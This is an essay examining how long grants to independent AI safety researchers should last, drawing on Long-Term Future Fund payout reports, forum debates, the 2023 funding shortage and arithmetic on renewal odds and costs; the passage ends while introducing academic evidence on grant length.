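# How long grants to independent AI safety researchers should last

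## How individual grants worked and how long they lasted, 2019 to early 2023

Independent AI safety researchers work without an employer on keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Charitable funders and private donors make grants to them as individuals, usually for three months to a year. Some of these researchers are trying the field for the first time, after a degree or a job in software. Others have published for years and either prefer to work alone or have not found a job.

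Funders and researchers disagree about how long grants to independent AI safety researchers should last. A short grant lets a funder find out cheaply whether a researcher does good work, and stop paying if not. Researchers answer that short grants keep them applying for money and worrying about when it will run out. In this debate, grant length means the period of work that a grant pays for. Runway is how long a researcher can keep working before their money runs out, which may be longer than the grant for someone with savings and shorter for someone with an unexpected tax bill. A stipend is grant money for living costs, as opposed to equipment or computing. A renewal is a further grant to the same person, for which they must apply again.

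For most of this period the main funder of independent researchers was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gave small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, said in 2020 that it favoured individuals because Open Philanthropy, the one large funder in the area, very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many private donors disliked giving to people without charity status because the gifts were not tax-deductible. The LTFF filled a good part of this gap in small grants. It spent $1.4 million in 2020. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out about $12 million in 327 grants, not all of them for AI safety.

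### From application to renewal

During a public question session in December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) first said that applying should take 30 to 60 minutes for a well-developed project, then corrected this to between one and four hours. Managers scored each application from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact, and generally funded those that averaged 2.5 or more. One manager's high score could therefore get a grant funded even if the others were lukewarm. In 2020 the fund gave grants to roughly 15–30% of applicants, excluding those who were obviously unsuitable.

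Applicants' odds later improved. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its previous sixteen months, gives an acceptance rate of 50% on a similar basis, even though monthly applications had risen from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023. The median reply took 29 days, though some applicants waited far longer.

When a manager wanted to fund someone, they reviewed and adjusted the applicant's budget, and the fund's chair and the director of its parent organisation checked the result. Once funded, researchers had to handle tasks that an employer normally takes care of, including tax, which could be confusing. Staff had said that many grantees paid tax and that doing so would be reasonable, but one grantee living in Brazil later hired a lawyer and learned that the grant was exempt.

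Every grantee had to send in a progress report on how they had spent the money. Adam Gleave, then a fund manager, explained that the managers evaluated the work in detail only if the grantee applied for a renewal. Otherwise they looked back informally, mostly at grants that had been controversial or had turned out especially well or badly. Many grants were too small to justify a proper evaluation. Funders who want to follow the work more closely can use check-ins, which are reports or conversations during the grant about how things are going. They can also pay the grant in parts, called tranches, with later tranches often depending on progress.

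So the LTFF mainly judged a researcher's output when they applied for renewal. One participant in the question session asked whether managers wrote down in advance what results would make a grant worth renewing. A manager answered that they had sometimes noted informally what would convince them that a grant was a good idea, but had no formal process. Researchers therefore probably had no agreed target to work toward during a grant. They also had to decide how long before the money ran out to apply for more, and if they applied early, they would have less finished work to show.

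### Lengths and amounts

The table gives eleven stipends for individual researchers. Adam Shimi's comes from the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report, and the other ten come from Bergal and colleagues' published list. "Alignment" means making AI systems pursue what people intend. The monthly figures are each stipend divided by the number of months it covered, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

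| Researcher | Length | Amount | Per month | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liam Carroll | 6 weeks | $8,000 | $5,300 | Blog posts explaining a mathematical theory of learning to computer scientists |
| Jacques Thibodeau | 3 months | $22,000 | $7,300 | A dataset and a software tool for alignment researchers |
| Arun Jose | 4 months | $15,478 | $3,900 | Independent alignment research and study |
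| Iván Godoy | 6 months | $6,000 | $1,000 | Full-time study and research, and starting a local group in Buenos Aires |
| Joseph Bloom | 6 months | $50,000 | $8,300 | Working out the internal mechanisms of decision transformers, a type of AI model that chooses actions |
| Max Kaufmann | 9 months | $45,000 | $5,000 | Early-career alignment work with the researcher Owain Evans and others |
| Adam Shimi | 1 year | $60,000 | $5,000 | Moving from theoretical computer science to alignment research |
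| John Wentworth | 1 year | $180,000 | $15,000 | Research on "natural abstraction", the idea that different minds settle on similar concepts |
| Alexander Turner | 1 year | $220,000 | $18,300 | Research on how training forms values in an AI system |
| Zhengbo Xiang | 18 months | $30,000 | $1,700 | Study, and a research agenda on AI systems that accept correction |
| Vanessa Kosoy | 2 years | $100,000 | $4,200 | Half a stipend for a mathematical approach to alignment |

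Length and generosity plainly did not go together. Local pay and living costs explain some of the spread, and so does experience.

Six months was the most common length. Many entries in the 2022–23 list have no stated duration, but about 78 AI safety stipends do. By a rough count, 27 of those lasted six months, 22 lasted three to five months, and 5 were shorter. Another 6 lasted seven to nine months, 15 lasted a year, and only 3 lasted longer than a year. More than two thirds of these stipends therefore lasted six months or less. The count is rough because some grants combined research with running a course or a student group, and because 52 grantees asked the fund to leave their grants out of the report.

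A good record increased the size of a researcher's next grant more than its length. Turner received $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021, a $31,500 supplement to a year's fellowship in 2022, and $220,000 in April 2023. Habryka, who evaluated the 2023 grant, had never been excited about Turner's research directions, but thought the work was good enough that these were probably among the best grants the fund had made in recent years. The $220,000 was still for one year. In 2021, four of the six fund managers gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score, and he got $35,000 to test one empirical claim. His next grant, in September 2022, was five times as large and lasted a year. Kosoy did get a two-year grant, but the LTFF paid only half of her stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, paid the other half.

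### What the managers wanted from a first grant

The managers explained their reasoning in the December 2020 question session. One participant had noticed that few individuals seemed to get a second or third grant, and worried that people would return to safer jobs in universities and established organisations if they could expect only one grant.

Gleave replied that the fund was happy to renew when someone had made strong progress and independent work was still their best option. The LTFF had just renewed its support for Robert Miles and Joe Collman, whom it had first funded in 2019. But Gleave expected that most grants would not be renewed, because many paid for a one-off project or for retraining in a new field. The bar also tended to be higher for renewals than for first grants. The LTFF practised what its managers called hits-based giving, which meant backing projects that would probably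 fail, on the view that the occasional big success would make up for the rest. After the first grant, it did not want to keep funding something that was clearly not working.

Organisations tend to pass over candidates who might be excellent but might equally disappoint, because firing people is bad for morale, and internships and probation periods take up supervisors' time. A grant let such a person work for a while and build a portfolio that employers could assess. Asya Bergal, another manager, said that if a newcomer turned out to be good, the fund had in some sense "paid for a whole lifetime of high-quality AI safety research". By that reasoning, a funder should try many people, and shorter first grants let it try more of them on a fixed budget.

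It gives much less guidance on what should happen to the people who pass, and the managers disagreed about that. Gleave thought it hard to do great work alone and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some colleagues worried more about bad incentives inside established institutions, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent researchers long term.

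Linda Linsefors, who was trying to build looser networks for researchers outside organisations, objected that there were not enough openings. She argued that every entry-level job in AI safety was competitive, so failing to get one was weak evidence that a person would have done badly in it. Long-Term Future Fund managers largely accepted this. Bergal said it was one reason she was excited about funding independent work, and Gleave agreed that the jobs were competitive. He was glad to offer what he called "bridge" funding to people just short of the hiring bar, but would rather help organisations grow faster than have a large share of the field work alone for years. Linsefors replied that the founders of the existing safety organisations had managed without AI safety mentors.

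Gleave's own estimates are hard to reconcile with six-month grants. He estimated that most safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly, and guessed that their growth would overtake the supply of new talent in roughly three to seven years. If he was right, many people on bridge funding would need to renew it several times, and would face the higher bar each time.

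Habryka was also "pretty worried" and said the process involved a lot of unnecessary uncertainty and risk. He saw the LTFF as something like a venture investor that starts projects and then hands them to other funders, and he was trying to get better at predicting which ones they would take. Gleave mentioned passing applications to other donors and raised the idea of "demo days", where grantees would present their work to several funders at once, but he doubted there were enough funders to make them worthwhile. Elsewhere in the session, he listed enough runway to avoid financial insecurity among the things worth funding for people already doing great work.

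Gleave applied his standard to Shimi's grant a few months later. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund report that he set "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research, and he thought Shimi cleared it for three reasons. Shimi had a PhD, so he knew how to do research without much oversight. Evan Hubinger, an established alignment researcher, was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Shimi also wanted a job at an organisation but was finding the search hard during the pandemic, and the year's grant was meant to keep him working while he looked.

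The reasoning behind Bloom's six-month grant in 2023 was similar. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, urged Bloom to apply to safety organisations as well, because he believed people generally get more done inside one. He thought Bloom would probably not get any of those jobs, and that funding independent research was a good second choice.

### The six-month trial

By 2023 the LTFF had a nearly standard offer for newcomers, a trial grant of about three to six months to show whether they were suited to the work. A guest manager at the fund described it that year as roughly six months of alignment research at 70% of what the person could earn in industry, followed by continued support if they seemed to be doing well.

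Managers offered less than market pay mainly because full pay might attract people who wanted an unsupervised salary more than they wanted to do the research, and a manager can't easily monitor someone who works alone. According to Bergal and colleagues, the manager usually estimated the industry salary for similar work where the applicant lived, took 70% of it, and compared that with the request. If the two were close, the manager granted the request. If not, the manager considered changing the amount, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The guest manager thought that someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70% of that salary, while someone who could earn $50,000 might reasonably get all of it or more. Grantees did not normally move to full market pay after a successful trial.

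Under the rule, a software engineer who could earn $120,000 would get $84,000 a year, or $42,000 for a six-month trial. Habryka estimated that self-employed people need 20–40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration, so that $84,000 would be worth about as much as a salary of $60,000 to $70,000. Someone on that income can save only a limited amount for when the grant ends. The fund's director acknowledged in an appendix on pay that its stipends often offered less financial security than full-time employment.

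A researcher could not plan around the "if they seem to be doing well" part of the offer. It was a statement of intent, and the researcher had to apply again to get the money.

### A year at a time

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, 2020) describes how Richard Möhn left the field after his funding ended. Möhn lived in Kagoshima, Japan, and had been trying to become an alignment researcher since 2016, partly while holding a part-time job. Between January 2019 and January 2020 he had nine months of funding from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. He had settled on $5,000 a month, out of which he paid his own social insurance and tried to save for periods without funding. When the funding ended, he applied to the LTFF and to a similar fund at the EA Foundation, and both turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers carry out research projects, had accepted him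 and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself while it ran from March to May 2020.

Möhn did not blame the funders. He wrote that his results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to continue, that he had jumped between topics, and that he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning before trying to produce anything. The mistake he regretted most was rushing to produce results and get hired, so although a funder could fairly read his account as short funding working as intended, that is not the only lesson to take from it.

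A grant of a few months, with the next depending on what the researcher has to show, pushes a beginner in that direction.

In 2021 a commenter under the post *How to turn money into AI safety?* wrote that a first grant was quite easy to get, but that the trouble came afterwards. Even with funding for a year or two, a researcher had no plan beyond looking for a job at one of the big labs. The commenter added that winning a new grant every year for ten years would be very stressful, and that nobody knew whether it was possible.

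The same commenter thought paying for projects was the wrong model for this kind of work. It depends on people leaving what they are doing, completing a project in a year and going back. A newcomer to alignment probably needs a year of study before they can do the project, and after two years away they may be unable to return to their old career.

Renewals also affected which work people chose. The commenter kept hearing that the field needed textbooks, courses and clear summaries of existing research, but had never seen anyone get a grant or a job on the basis of such work instead of research results. Time spent on it left less research to show at the next application. The commenter had therefore held back from the larger projects of this kind, despite thinking they were probably the most important things to do for the field.

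Others in the thread disagreed about whether more money would help. One argued that large sums would lead people to try to impress grantmakers, since nobody yet knew how to measure progress in alignment. Another thought scarcity was the worse influence, because each rejection makes an applicant less idealistic and teaches them to guess what grantmakers like. Neither had data, but if the second view is right, the number of applications matters as well as the amount of money, and a researcher on six-month grants faces a funding decision twice a year.

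## Running out of money between grants, 2022 to 2024

A researcher who waits until one grant ends before applying for the next will spend weeks or months without pay. To avoid this, they have to apply before the current grant ends, with enough lead time for the funder to decide and pay, and preferably enough to find other work if the application is rejected.

In 2021 a short lead time was enough. John Wentworth, who researches natural abstraction, wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that each application took him about a day and that decisions typically came back in about a month. He expected to make about $90,000 that year and encouraged others to follow him, partly because the LTFF was complaining that it had too few good projects to fund. He could apply quickly because he had already explained his ideas online, where the fund's managers could read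 them. On his account, filling in the form is a small part of the work of getting a renewal. A researcher mostly needs work to show, and a long lead time leaves less of the grant period to produce it.

### Waiting for an answer

Two years later many applicants were waiting much longer. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Linchuan Zhang (2023), who was then working almost full time for the LTFF, put its median reply time at about a month and the average at about two, and called this "obviously very bad". If the quicker half of applicants waited about a month at most, the slower half must have waited about three months or more on average. One person who had applied at the end of April 2023 emailed the fund twice over the next four months and heard nothing.

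A commenter in the same session pointed out that the two-month average presumably included many easy decisions. The fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks. Managers apologised for the website but disagreed about the rest of the criticism. One replied that the fund had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in sixteen months, mostly with part-time staff, and that people made similar complaints about other funders. Another said the number of grants had grown about fivefold in one to two years. A commenter with experience of ordinary charity fundraising guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders.

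That comparison is fair to the LTFF but doesn't help its grantees much. A university lecturer waiting six months for a research grant still draws a salary, and a charity usually has reserves, but an independent researcher may have neither.

Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager, tried to offer faster grants. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023), he promised a decision in 30 to 60 days, around the start of August. Applicants who needed money sooner could opt into "venture grants", which certain evaluators could approve on their own, and hear back within 14 days. On 29 July the organisers emailed the more than 200 applicants who had chosen that option and also wanted to stay in the main round. They wrote that the time for venture grants was over and that the main round would take another two to three weeks, according to Emmanuel Nnadi, an applicant who quoted the email. One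 person got an answer within a week but still had no money two months later. They could manage, but worried about anyone who had planned around the dates.

Lightspeed's organiser said the main delay was in waiting for funders to decide how much to give and through which evaluators. He had allowed a week for this and now expected it to take three. He later said that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant, and that the main decisions were at most a week or two late. The two-week claim seems to conflict with the July email, which went out 23 days after applications closed. Still, these delays were modest compared with the LTFF's.

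JJ Hepburn, who had shut down the organisation AI Safety Support, thought Lightspeed had handled its delays well because it gave applicants a clear date and kept them informed. Hepburn cared more about certainty than speed, and thought it was worse to expect a decision in 30 days and get it in 35 than to expect it in 90 and get it in 85. Publishing a median wait can add to the worry, because an applicant five days past it doesn't know whether to send a reminder. Hepburn had lost a lot of sleep over one LTFF decision and ran out of money while waiting for it. By then Hepburn had decided never to go through another application, so a yes would have paid for only one more period of work.

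### Reapplying partway through

The table shows how many months of work a researcher has done when they reapply. The numbers are illustrative and assume the researcher starts work on the day the grant begins.

| Lead time | 3-month grant | 6-month grant | 12-month grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 months | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 months | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 months | Must apply before starting | 0 | 6 |

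If researchers have to apply for their next grant three months before the current one ends, someone on a six-month trial grant has only three months' work to show, and a beginner may spend most of that time reading. Someone on a twelve-month grant has nine months' work to show, three times as much.

When Wagner (2022) asked in *Grantees* how people living on grants arranged their finances and careers, one commenter thought that someone who learned three months ahead that their grant would not be renewed could probably find other work in time. A reply may take three months, so a researcher who wants to be sure of that much warning has to apply six months before the money ends, which is the first day of a six-month grant.

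Short grants also require more renewals. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, a researcher on yearly grants has an 80% chance of being funded for two years, because that takes one renewal. On six-month grants it takes three, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. On average, the yearly grantee would get 21.6 months of funding out of 24, and the six-month grantee would get 17.7. For the six-month grantee to have the same 80% chance, each renewal would need about a 93% chance of success.

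The 80% renewal rate is invented. In the 2022 thread, Zhang mentioned not knowing how often grantees got renewals, and the LTFF's published acceptance rates combine first applications and renewals. Giving every renewal the same odds is also a simplification. The twelve-month grantee has more work to show, which should help, but is asking for twice as much money, which may not. Later renewals are probably easier than the first, because the funder knows the researcher better. The 51% assumes that each decision is independent of the others. At the opposite extreme, the funder makes up its mind about someone at the first renewal and never changes it, so both researchers have an 80% chance. People can also apply to a different funder after a rejection, and some of those who drop out were not doing good work, which the funder wanted to find out.

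Frequent renewals do more damage the more that decisions depend on things other than the research, such as how much money the fund has that month.

### The 2023 shortage

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it a foundation that had given generously to AI safety. The LTFF raised its bar for grants at the end of the year. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, but in 2023 it replaced its fixed grants with an offer to match public donations two to one, up to a limit. EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, expected this to bring in about $360,000 a month, which would leave about $640,000 a month of worthwhile projects unfunded. At the start of July the LTFF had just under $1 million in reserve, about what it had been spending each month.

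The fund put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its bar on hold, neither paying nor rejecting them. At least one applicant suspected they were in this group but had not heard from the fund. Zhang acknowledged that holding grants also slowed replies, because managers were waiting for donations, trying to interest other funders, and fundraising when they would otherwise have been answering applicants.

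In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023), Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked good people and projects, but that this had reversed within a month or two. He was relying on casual conversations, but figures from Lightspeed support his account. Its organiser wrote in a comment on *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023) that Lightspeed had received about 600 requests for a total of around $150 million, of which he thought $15–20 million worth funding by his usual standard. He expected to have $5–10 million to give, and the round eventually paid out about $10 million.

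A shortage like this affects people on short grants first because their money runs out sooner. If grant end dates are evenly spread, half of six-month grants end during a three-month shortage, compared with a quarter of yearly grants. In a six-month shortage, all six-month grants end, as do half of yearly grants. Someone whose yearly grant began in May 2023 could have missed the worst of the shortage without knowing.

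The people on short grants also tend to be the ones a funder will cut. Wentworth thought paying newcomers to study now made "a lot less sense" to grantmakers, and newcomers are the usual recipients of trial grants. Organisations were better placed. A commenter at FAR, a safety research organisation, said Open Philanthropy gave organisations exit grants when it stopped supporting them. Another commenter calculated that Open Philanthropy had spent about fourteen times as much on AI safety in 2022 as the LTFF, on which individuals depended, and argued that a known organisation might find $1 million easier to get than an individual would find $10,000. Someone else replied that the deciding factor was whether the grantmakers knew you. That seems at least as plausible, but it would still leave newcomers at a disadvantage.

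The shortage was partly one of staff. Habryka said that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time people. Short grants add to that workload. A hundred researchers on six-month grants submit about 200 applications a year if they all keep going, compared with 100 on yearly grants. Slow replies also force them to apply earlier, when they have less to show. New applicants probably account for much more of the growth than renewals do, but reviewing the same people twice a year still takes time from a fund that is short of evaluators.

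The worst of the shortage passed fairly quickly. At the end of August, Zhang and Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, appealed to donors in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023). Habryka was especially worried about graduates of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, who were applying for money to continue their work from the programme. He rated their applications above the usual quality and said they could not wait. By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and Zhang no longer thought it would be very short of money over the next six months.

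In the LTFF's next payout report, which covers May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues say that the bar for funding peaked around September 2023, then fell back to about its early 2023 level. Over those eleven months, the fund accepted 24% of the applications it didn't immediately dismiss, compared with 50% in the previous sixteen months.

### Three researchers

One safety researcher misjudged the funding situation in 2023 and applied late. The application failed, and they had to pause their research. They were in no danger of going hungry and called the late application their own mistake, but it was an easy one to make. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, which may be by the same person, describes asking people in the field about money for six months without once hearing that it was short. Its author had started a project before the grant for it was confirmed,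 and the grant fell through.

By contrast, Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher in the United States, kept his old job until his first one-year grant was final, and every renewal up to August 2022 arrived well before the previous grant ran out. In one calendar year he received 26 months' pay. In Wagner's thread, Byrnes argued that a grant this year is strong evidence of a grant next year, since the researcher will have more experience and better connections. He made exceptions for a researcher who wastes the money and gets a bad reputation, and for a general fall in funding. He thought such a fall was unlikely in the near future, but FTX collapsed three months later.

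Zhang replied to Byrnes the same day, agreeing in general but not about first grants. A funder may back a newcomer who has only a 20% chance of proving excellent, so most such people should not expect a second grant. Zhang therefore urged people on three-month or one-year grants not to consider them as secure as an ordinary job unless the grantmaker had explicitly told them so. Zhang also expected most independent researchers to have well-paid alternatives. A father of two in the thread was over 90% confident of finding full-time work within a week or two of a grant ending. Not everyone will have such options, and another commenter pointed out that contractors in the United States normally get no unemployment insurance.

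Logan Smith's funding shows that a series of short grants can provide steady support. The LTFF paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Zhang and colleagues describe a grant for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but the results that excited them came from work on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. The fund also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the team's paper. Zhang thought this line of research, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023.

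A senior figure in the field read a draft and strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on and the independent paper did not. Zhang found that plausible but was not fully convinced, and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it. Either way, Smith's team published serious research while funded by six-month grants. But Smith appears in a list of grants that the fund chose to highlight. If each renewal had an independent 80% chance of success, about half of all researchers would get through three, and the rest would not appear in payout reports. Smith's case doesn't show how many good projects ended at the first or second renewal.

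### Covering the gap

The researcher who had to stop said they could live with big swings in income if they knew about them six months ahead. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* asks funders to post a line or two every few months giving the requests received and the money available, which they could start doing at once. Lightspeed's organiser offered to tell applicants their odds privately, and some applicants' odds were above 95%.

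Hepburn wanted fixed application rounds with a decision date that the funder could easily meet. Someone in that thread objected that a single timetable would suit neither the grants that need an answer within days, which include some of the best, nor those that take far longer to evaluate. Hepburn answered that the urgent cases should be left to a different fund.

Another commenter in 2023 proposed bridge loans to support researchers between a grant decision and the payment. A charity could run the scheme, or charge funders a fee for it. Lightspeed's organiser liked the idea and said that venture grants were meant to serve roughly this purpose, but their own legal and financial setup was running late. Loans are also only safe for researchers whose grants have been approved, because anyone still waiting for a decision would be borrowing against a grant they might never receive.

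Researchers can also ask funders to cover the gap between grants. One commenter recommended adding six months of living costs to every request, as consultants charge enough to cover the weeks between clients. That raises the cost of a one-year stipend by half and doubles the cost of a six-month one. But in the summer of 2023, Wentworth advised applicants that asking for less might improve their chances.

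## The 2023 argument over longer grants

In 2023 Ryan Carey, who researched causality and safe AI at Oxford, proposed a more direct way to reduce the gaps between grants. He asked whether funders should pay people for two to five years at a time. He posted the question on the EA Forum, a discussion site he had founded for the effective altruism movement, where many AI safety funders and grantees talked to each other. He had heard that organisations and individuals with substantial track records still applied every year, because funders refused them longer grants or they expected a refusal. Even very capable individuals normally got about twelve months.

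Longer grants would mean fewer applications for researchers to write and funders to read, and everyone could plan further ahead. Carey thought the biggest benefit was career security, which people value more as they get older, especially if they are raising children. The movement had made progress on salaries and offices but much less on stability. He suspected that grantmakers overlooked this because most of them had permanent jobs.

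Carey also thought that security might cost funders less than better pay. Some people had applied every year and never been refused, and they would probably return any money they didn't need. If a researcher is paid $80,000 a year and the funder has a 95% chance of wanting to renew each year, a three-year grant costs $240,000, while a series of one-year grants costs $228,200 on average. The longer grant therefore costs an extra $11,800, about half as much as a 10% pay rise over the same three years. If the chance of renewal is only 50% each year, the longer grant costs an extra $100,000.

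So the argument for longer grants works for people whose grants funders are already almost certain to renew, and Carey made roughly the same distinction. He accepted one-year grants for people early in their careers, who change projects more often, are less likely to merit several years of funding and, on average, need job security less. He found yearly applications hard to justify for people with a strong record.

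In a separate discussion, however, one researcher wanted funders to give beginners at least two years for initial exploration and to ask for less output. A regrantor on Manifund, a funding platform that gives individuals budgets to make grants, replied that this sounded a lot like paying for more PhDs.

### Objections and replies

The main objection came from a commenter posting as Austin, apparently Austin Chen, who runs Manifund. He argued that a funder who gives one senior person $300,000 for three years gives up the chance to fund someone better in the second and third years. He favoured higher salaries and didn't want insecurity for its own sake, but he wanted funders to be free to back the best people each year.

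A former grantee answered that short grants also shut people out. Parents, people supporting relatives, people with large mortgages and strong candidates who simply prefer a secure job may never apply. The former grantee had moved away from grant funding largely for this reason, and thought that even two years at a time would be a huge improvement. Carey wrote in a later comment that a big part of him wanted to leave AI safety for a while because the options for people leading their own research were so poor. Funders probably underestimate this loss, because they can count the newcomers they turn down but not the people who never apply.

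The former grantee also suggested letting either side end a long grant after a fixed notice period. That would largely remove Chen's worry about locking money in. With three months' notice, a funder that changed its mind about a researcher on $80,000 a year would owe at most another $20,000.

Chen also objected that most funders, including the LTFF and Manifund, don't have enough money to cover several years. They raise enough for about the next year, and donors complain if they seem to be holding money for longer. The donors don't know their plans years ahead either. In the *Grantees* thread a year earlier, Wagner had asked which funders could even make a long commitment. One programme that paid people to build local effective altruism groups had briefly allowed two-year renewals, then scrapped them because its own funding was uncertain.

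The former grantee replied that funders could restructure and explain the change to donors. That seems right for a fund with one large, patient donor, but it is much less convincing for the LTFF. Ten three-year grants at $80,000 a year would have committed $2.4 million, more than twice its reserve in July 2023. A small fund could still promise to keep funding a researcher for as long as it had the money, but the researcher would be as exposed to the next shortage as before.

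Chen also thought that security might lower output. He pointed to government jobs, tenured professors and big technology companies as examples of high security and low productivity per person. The former grantee asked for evidence and linked to research suggesting that insecurity harms people's work and health. Chen offered little evidence, citing only the ride-hailing service Uber and a designer he had hired through a freelance marketplace, who produced decent results very quickly. Another commenter suspected that freelancers spend much of their time looking for the next job, which a satisfied client wouldn't notice.

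Chen added that American companies rarely guarantee employees several years of work and can usually dismiss them for almost any reason. Someone replied that these employees still expect to stay indefinitely, while people on one-year contracts expect to reapply. Many people prefer an ordinary job with two weeks' notice, even though a one-year contract gives about 50 more weeks of legal protection.

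### The funder's sum

To illustrate Chen's point about newcomers, suppose six months' work costs $40,000. Funding ten people for a full year would cost $800,000. Giving them six-month trials and renewing the best three would cost $520,000. If the funder spent the $280,000 it saved on more newcomers and renewed 30% of them too, each person would cost $52,000 on average, and $800,000 would cover about 15 people instead of ten.

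Suppose one of the people the funder turned down would have had an important result in the tenth month. The funder saved $40,000 by ending the funding and will probably never learn what it lost. This mistake is easy to make when researchers have to reapply after three or four months.

Trials let the funder try 80/52 times as many people for the same money. They would therefore still find more good researchers than funding ten people for a year each, as long as the check recognises more than 52/80, or 65%, of the researchers whom a full year would have shown to be good.

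The threshold depends on what share of grants the funder expects to renew. If that share is *r*, a trial followed by a possible renewal costs (1 + *r*)/2 as much as a full-year grant, and the funder has to recognise at least that fraction of the good researchers at the check. If the funder would renew 80% of its grants to established researchers, the threshold for them is 90%, and checking at six months saves only a tenth of the money. This calculation therefore supports trials much more strongly for newcomers than for people with a track record.

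It also makes trials look somewhat better than they are. It assumes the extra applicants are as good as the first ten, and it leaves out the managers' time, though 15 trials need about 30 decisions, compared with ten for ten yearly grants. It counts every good researcher equally, but the LTFF hoped for a few very large successes. If the most original work is also the slowest to show results, a check that misses a quarter of good researchers could miss most of the value.

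*Designing Scientific Grants*, a review of the economics of research funding by Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), emphasises that staged grants are effective at getting researchers to use the money productively. But a funder can stage a grant without requiring a new application, for example by promising a year's money and releasing the second half after a check-in.

### Changing projects and explaining them

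Scher, another participant in the thread, thought Carey was probably right overall but raised a drawback of longer grants that nobody had mentioned. Someone with two years left on a grant has a reason to carry on with the same project even if better work has come up, whereas someone who has to apply every year anyway can propose a new project with about the same effort as the old one. Scher thought it unlikely, but not crazy, that this benefit was large enough to justify yearly applications.

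Much depends on how good people's current projects are and how well they choose new ones. Researchers could also change direction too often, for example by moving to testing AI models when a prominent funder gets excited about it and then to policy when that becomes fashionable. As a remedy, Scher suggested giving people three years of funding and making it clear that they could change direction. Some grantees already changed direction partway through a grant or returned money, but the norms were unclear.

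Another commenter argued that frequent checks favour work that is easy to explain. Suppose a funder wants projects in the top 10% for both value and ease of understanding. If the two qualities are unrelated, only 1% of projects qualify, and the funder passes over nine in ten of the most valuable ones. Researchers who know this will choose work they can explain at the next renewal. The commenter suggested paying motivated people a basic income for several years so that they could do whatever they thought most effective.

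The two qualities may well go together, since people who understand a problem deeply can often explain it. The commenter thought one might also occur without the other, because companies already have a reason to pay for valuable work that anyone can recognise. But a basic income leaves much of the difficulty in place, because the funder still has to choose who gets it based on work the funder can understand. With a longer grant, the researcher has to pass that test less often.

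### Three compromises

Chen proposed a monthly grant that would continue by default. The funder and the researcher would roughly agree on what the work should produce, and the researcher would then send regular updates instead of a full application. He borrowed a saying from software development, "if it hurts, do it more often". One person could imagine being really happy with this if the grantmaker was good, but pointed out that good grantmakers were already scarce. A hundred researchers would need 1,200 check-ins a year. At half an hour each, these would take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year.

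Someone else proposed payments that taper off. A funder that gives an organisation $1 million for one year would automatically give it $200,000 for the next. At the same ratio, a researcher with an $80,000 grant would get another $16,000, enough for about two and a half months at the old rate. The funder pays extra only when it doesn't renew, because otherwise the money can count towards the next grant. In the example of ten trials, giving the seven unsuccessful people $8,000 each would raise the total from $520,000 to $576,000, still far below $800,000.

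The third suggestion was an ongoing relationship with one grantmaker, who would tell the researcher what they needed to achieve and would normally continue the funding unless something went badly wrong. The commenter who favoured this thought it could provide most of the benefit of a three-year grant, and that Open Philanthropy sometimes came close to offering it. Another commenter disagreed, saying that since the collapse of FTX, few Open Philanthropy grantees seemed to know what would get them more money or when they would get a decision.

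The table compares these arrangements, along with the notice clause, for a researcher paid $80,000 a year.

| Arrangement | If nobody makes a new decision | Money still to come once the funder decides to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One-year grant with a new application | Pay ends after twelve months | Whatever is left of the year |
| Monthly grant that continues by default | Pay continues | Up to about $6,700 |
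| Three-year grant with three months' notice | Pay continues until the end of year three | Up to $20,000 |
| One-year grant that tapers to 20% | Pay falls sharply after twelve months | $16,000, plus whatever is left of the year |
| Ongoing relationship | Pay probably continues | Depends on the grantmaker |

The monthly grant removes most of the paperwork but gives a researcher the least warning before funding ends. It could work well with a notice period of several months, which would cost the funder little if it rarely ended anyone's funding.

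### Evidence from academic science

Nobody in the thread had figures on how grant length affects AI safety research. Economists have studied the question in universities, where grants last for years.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically paid for a specific project for three to five years, and the money stopped if the renewal failed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, usually appointed scientists for five years and let them change projects. The institute was lenient at the first review and gave anyone it dropped two more years of reduced funding, much like the tapering payments the commenter proposed.

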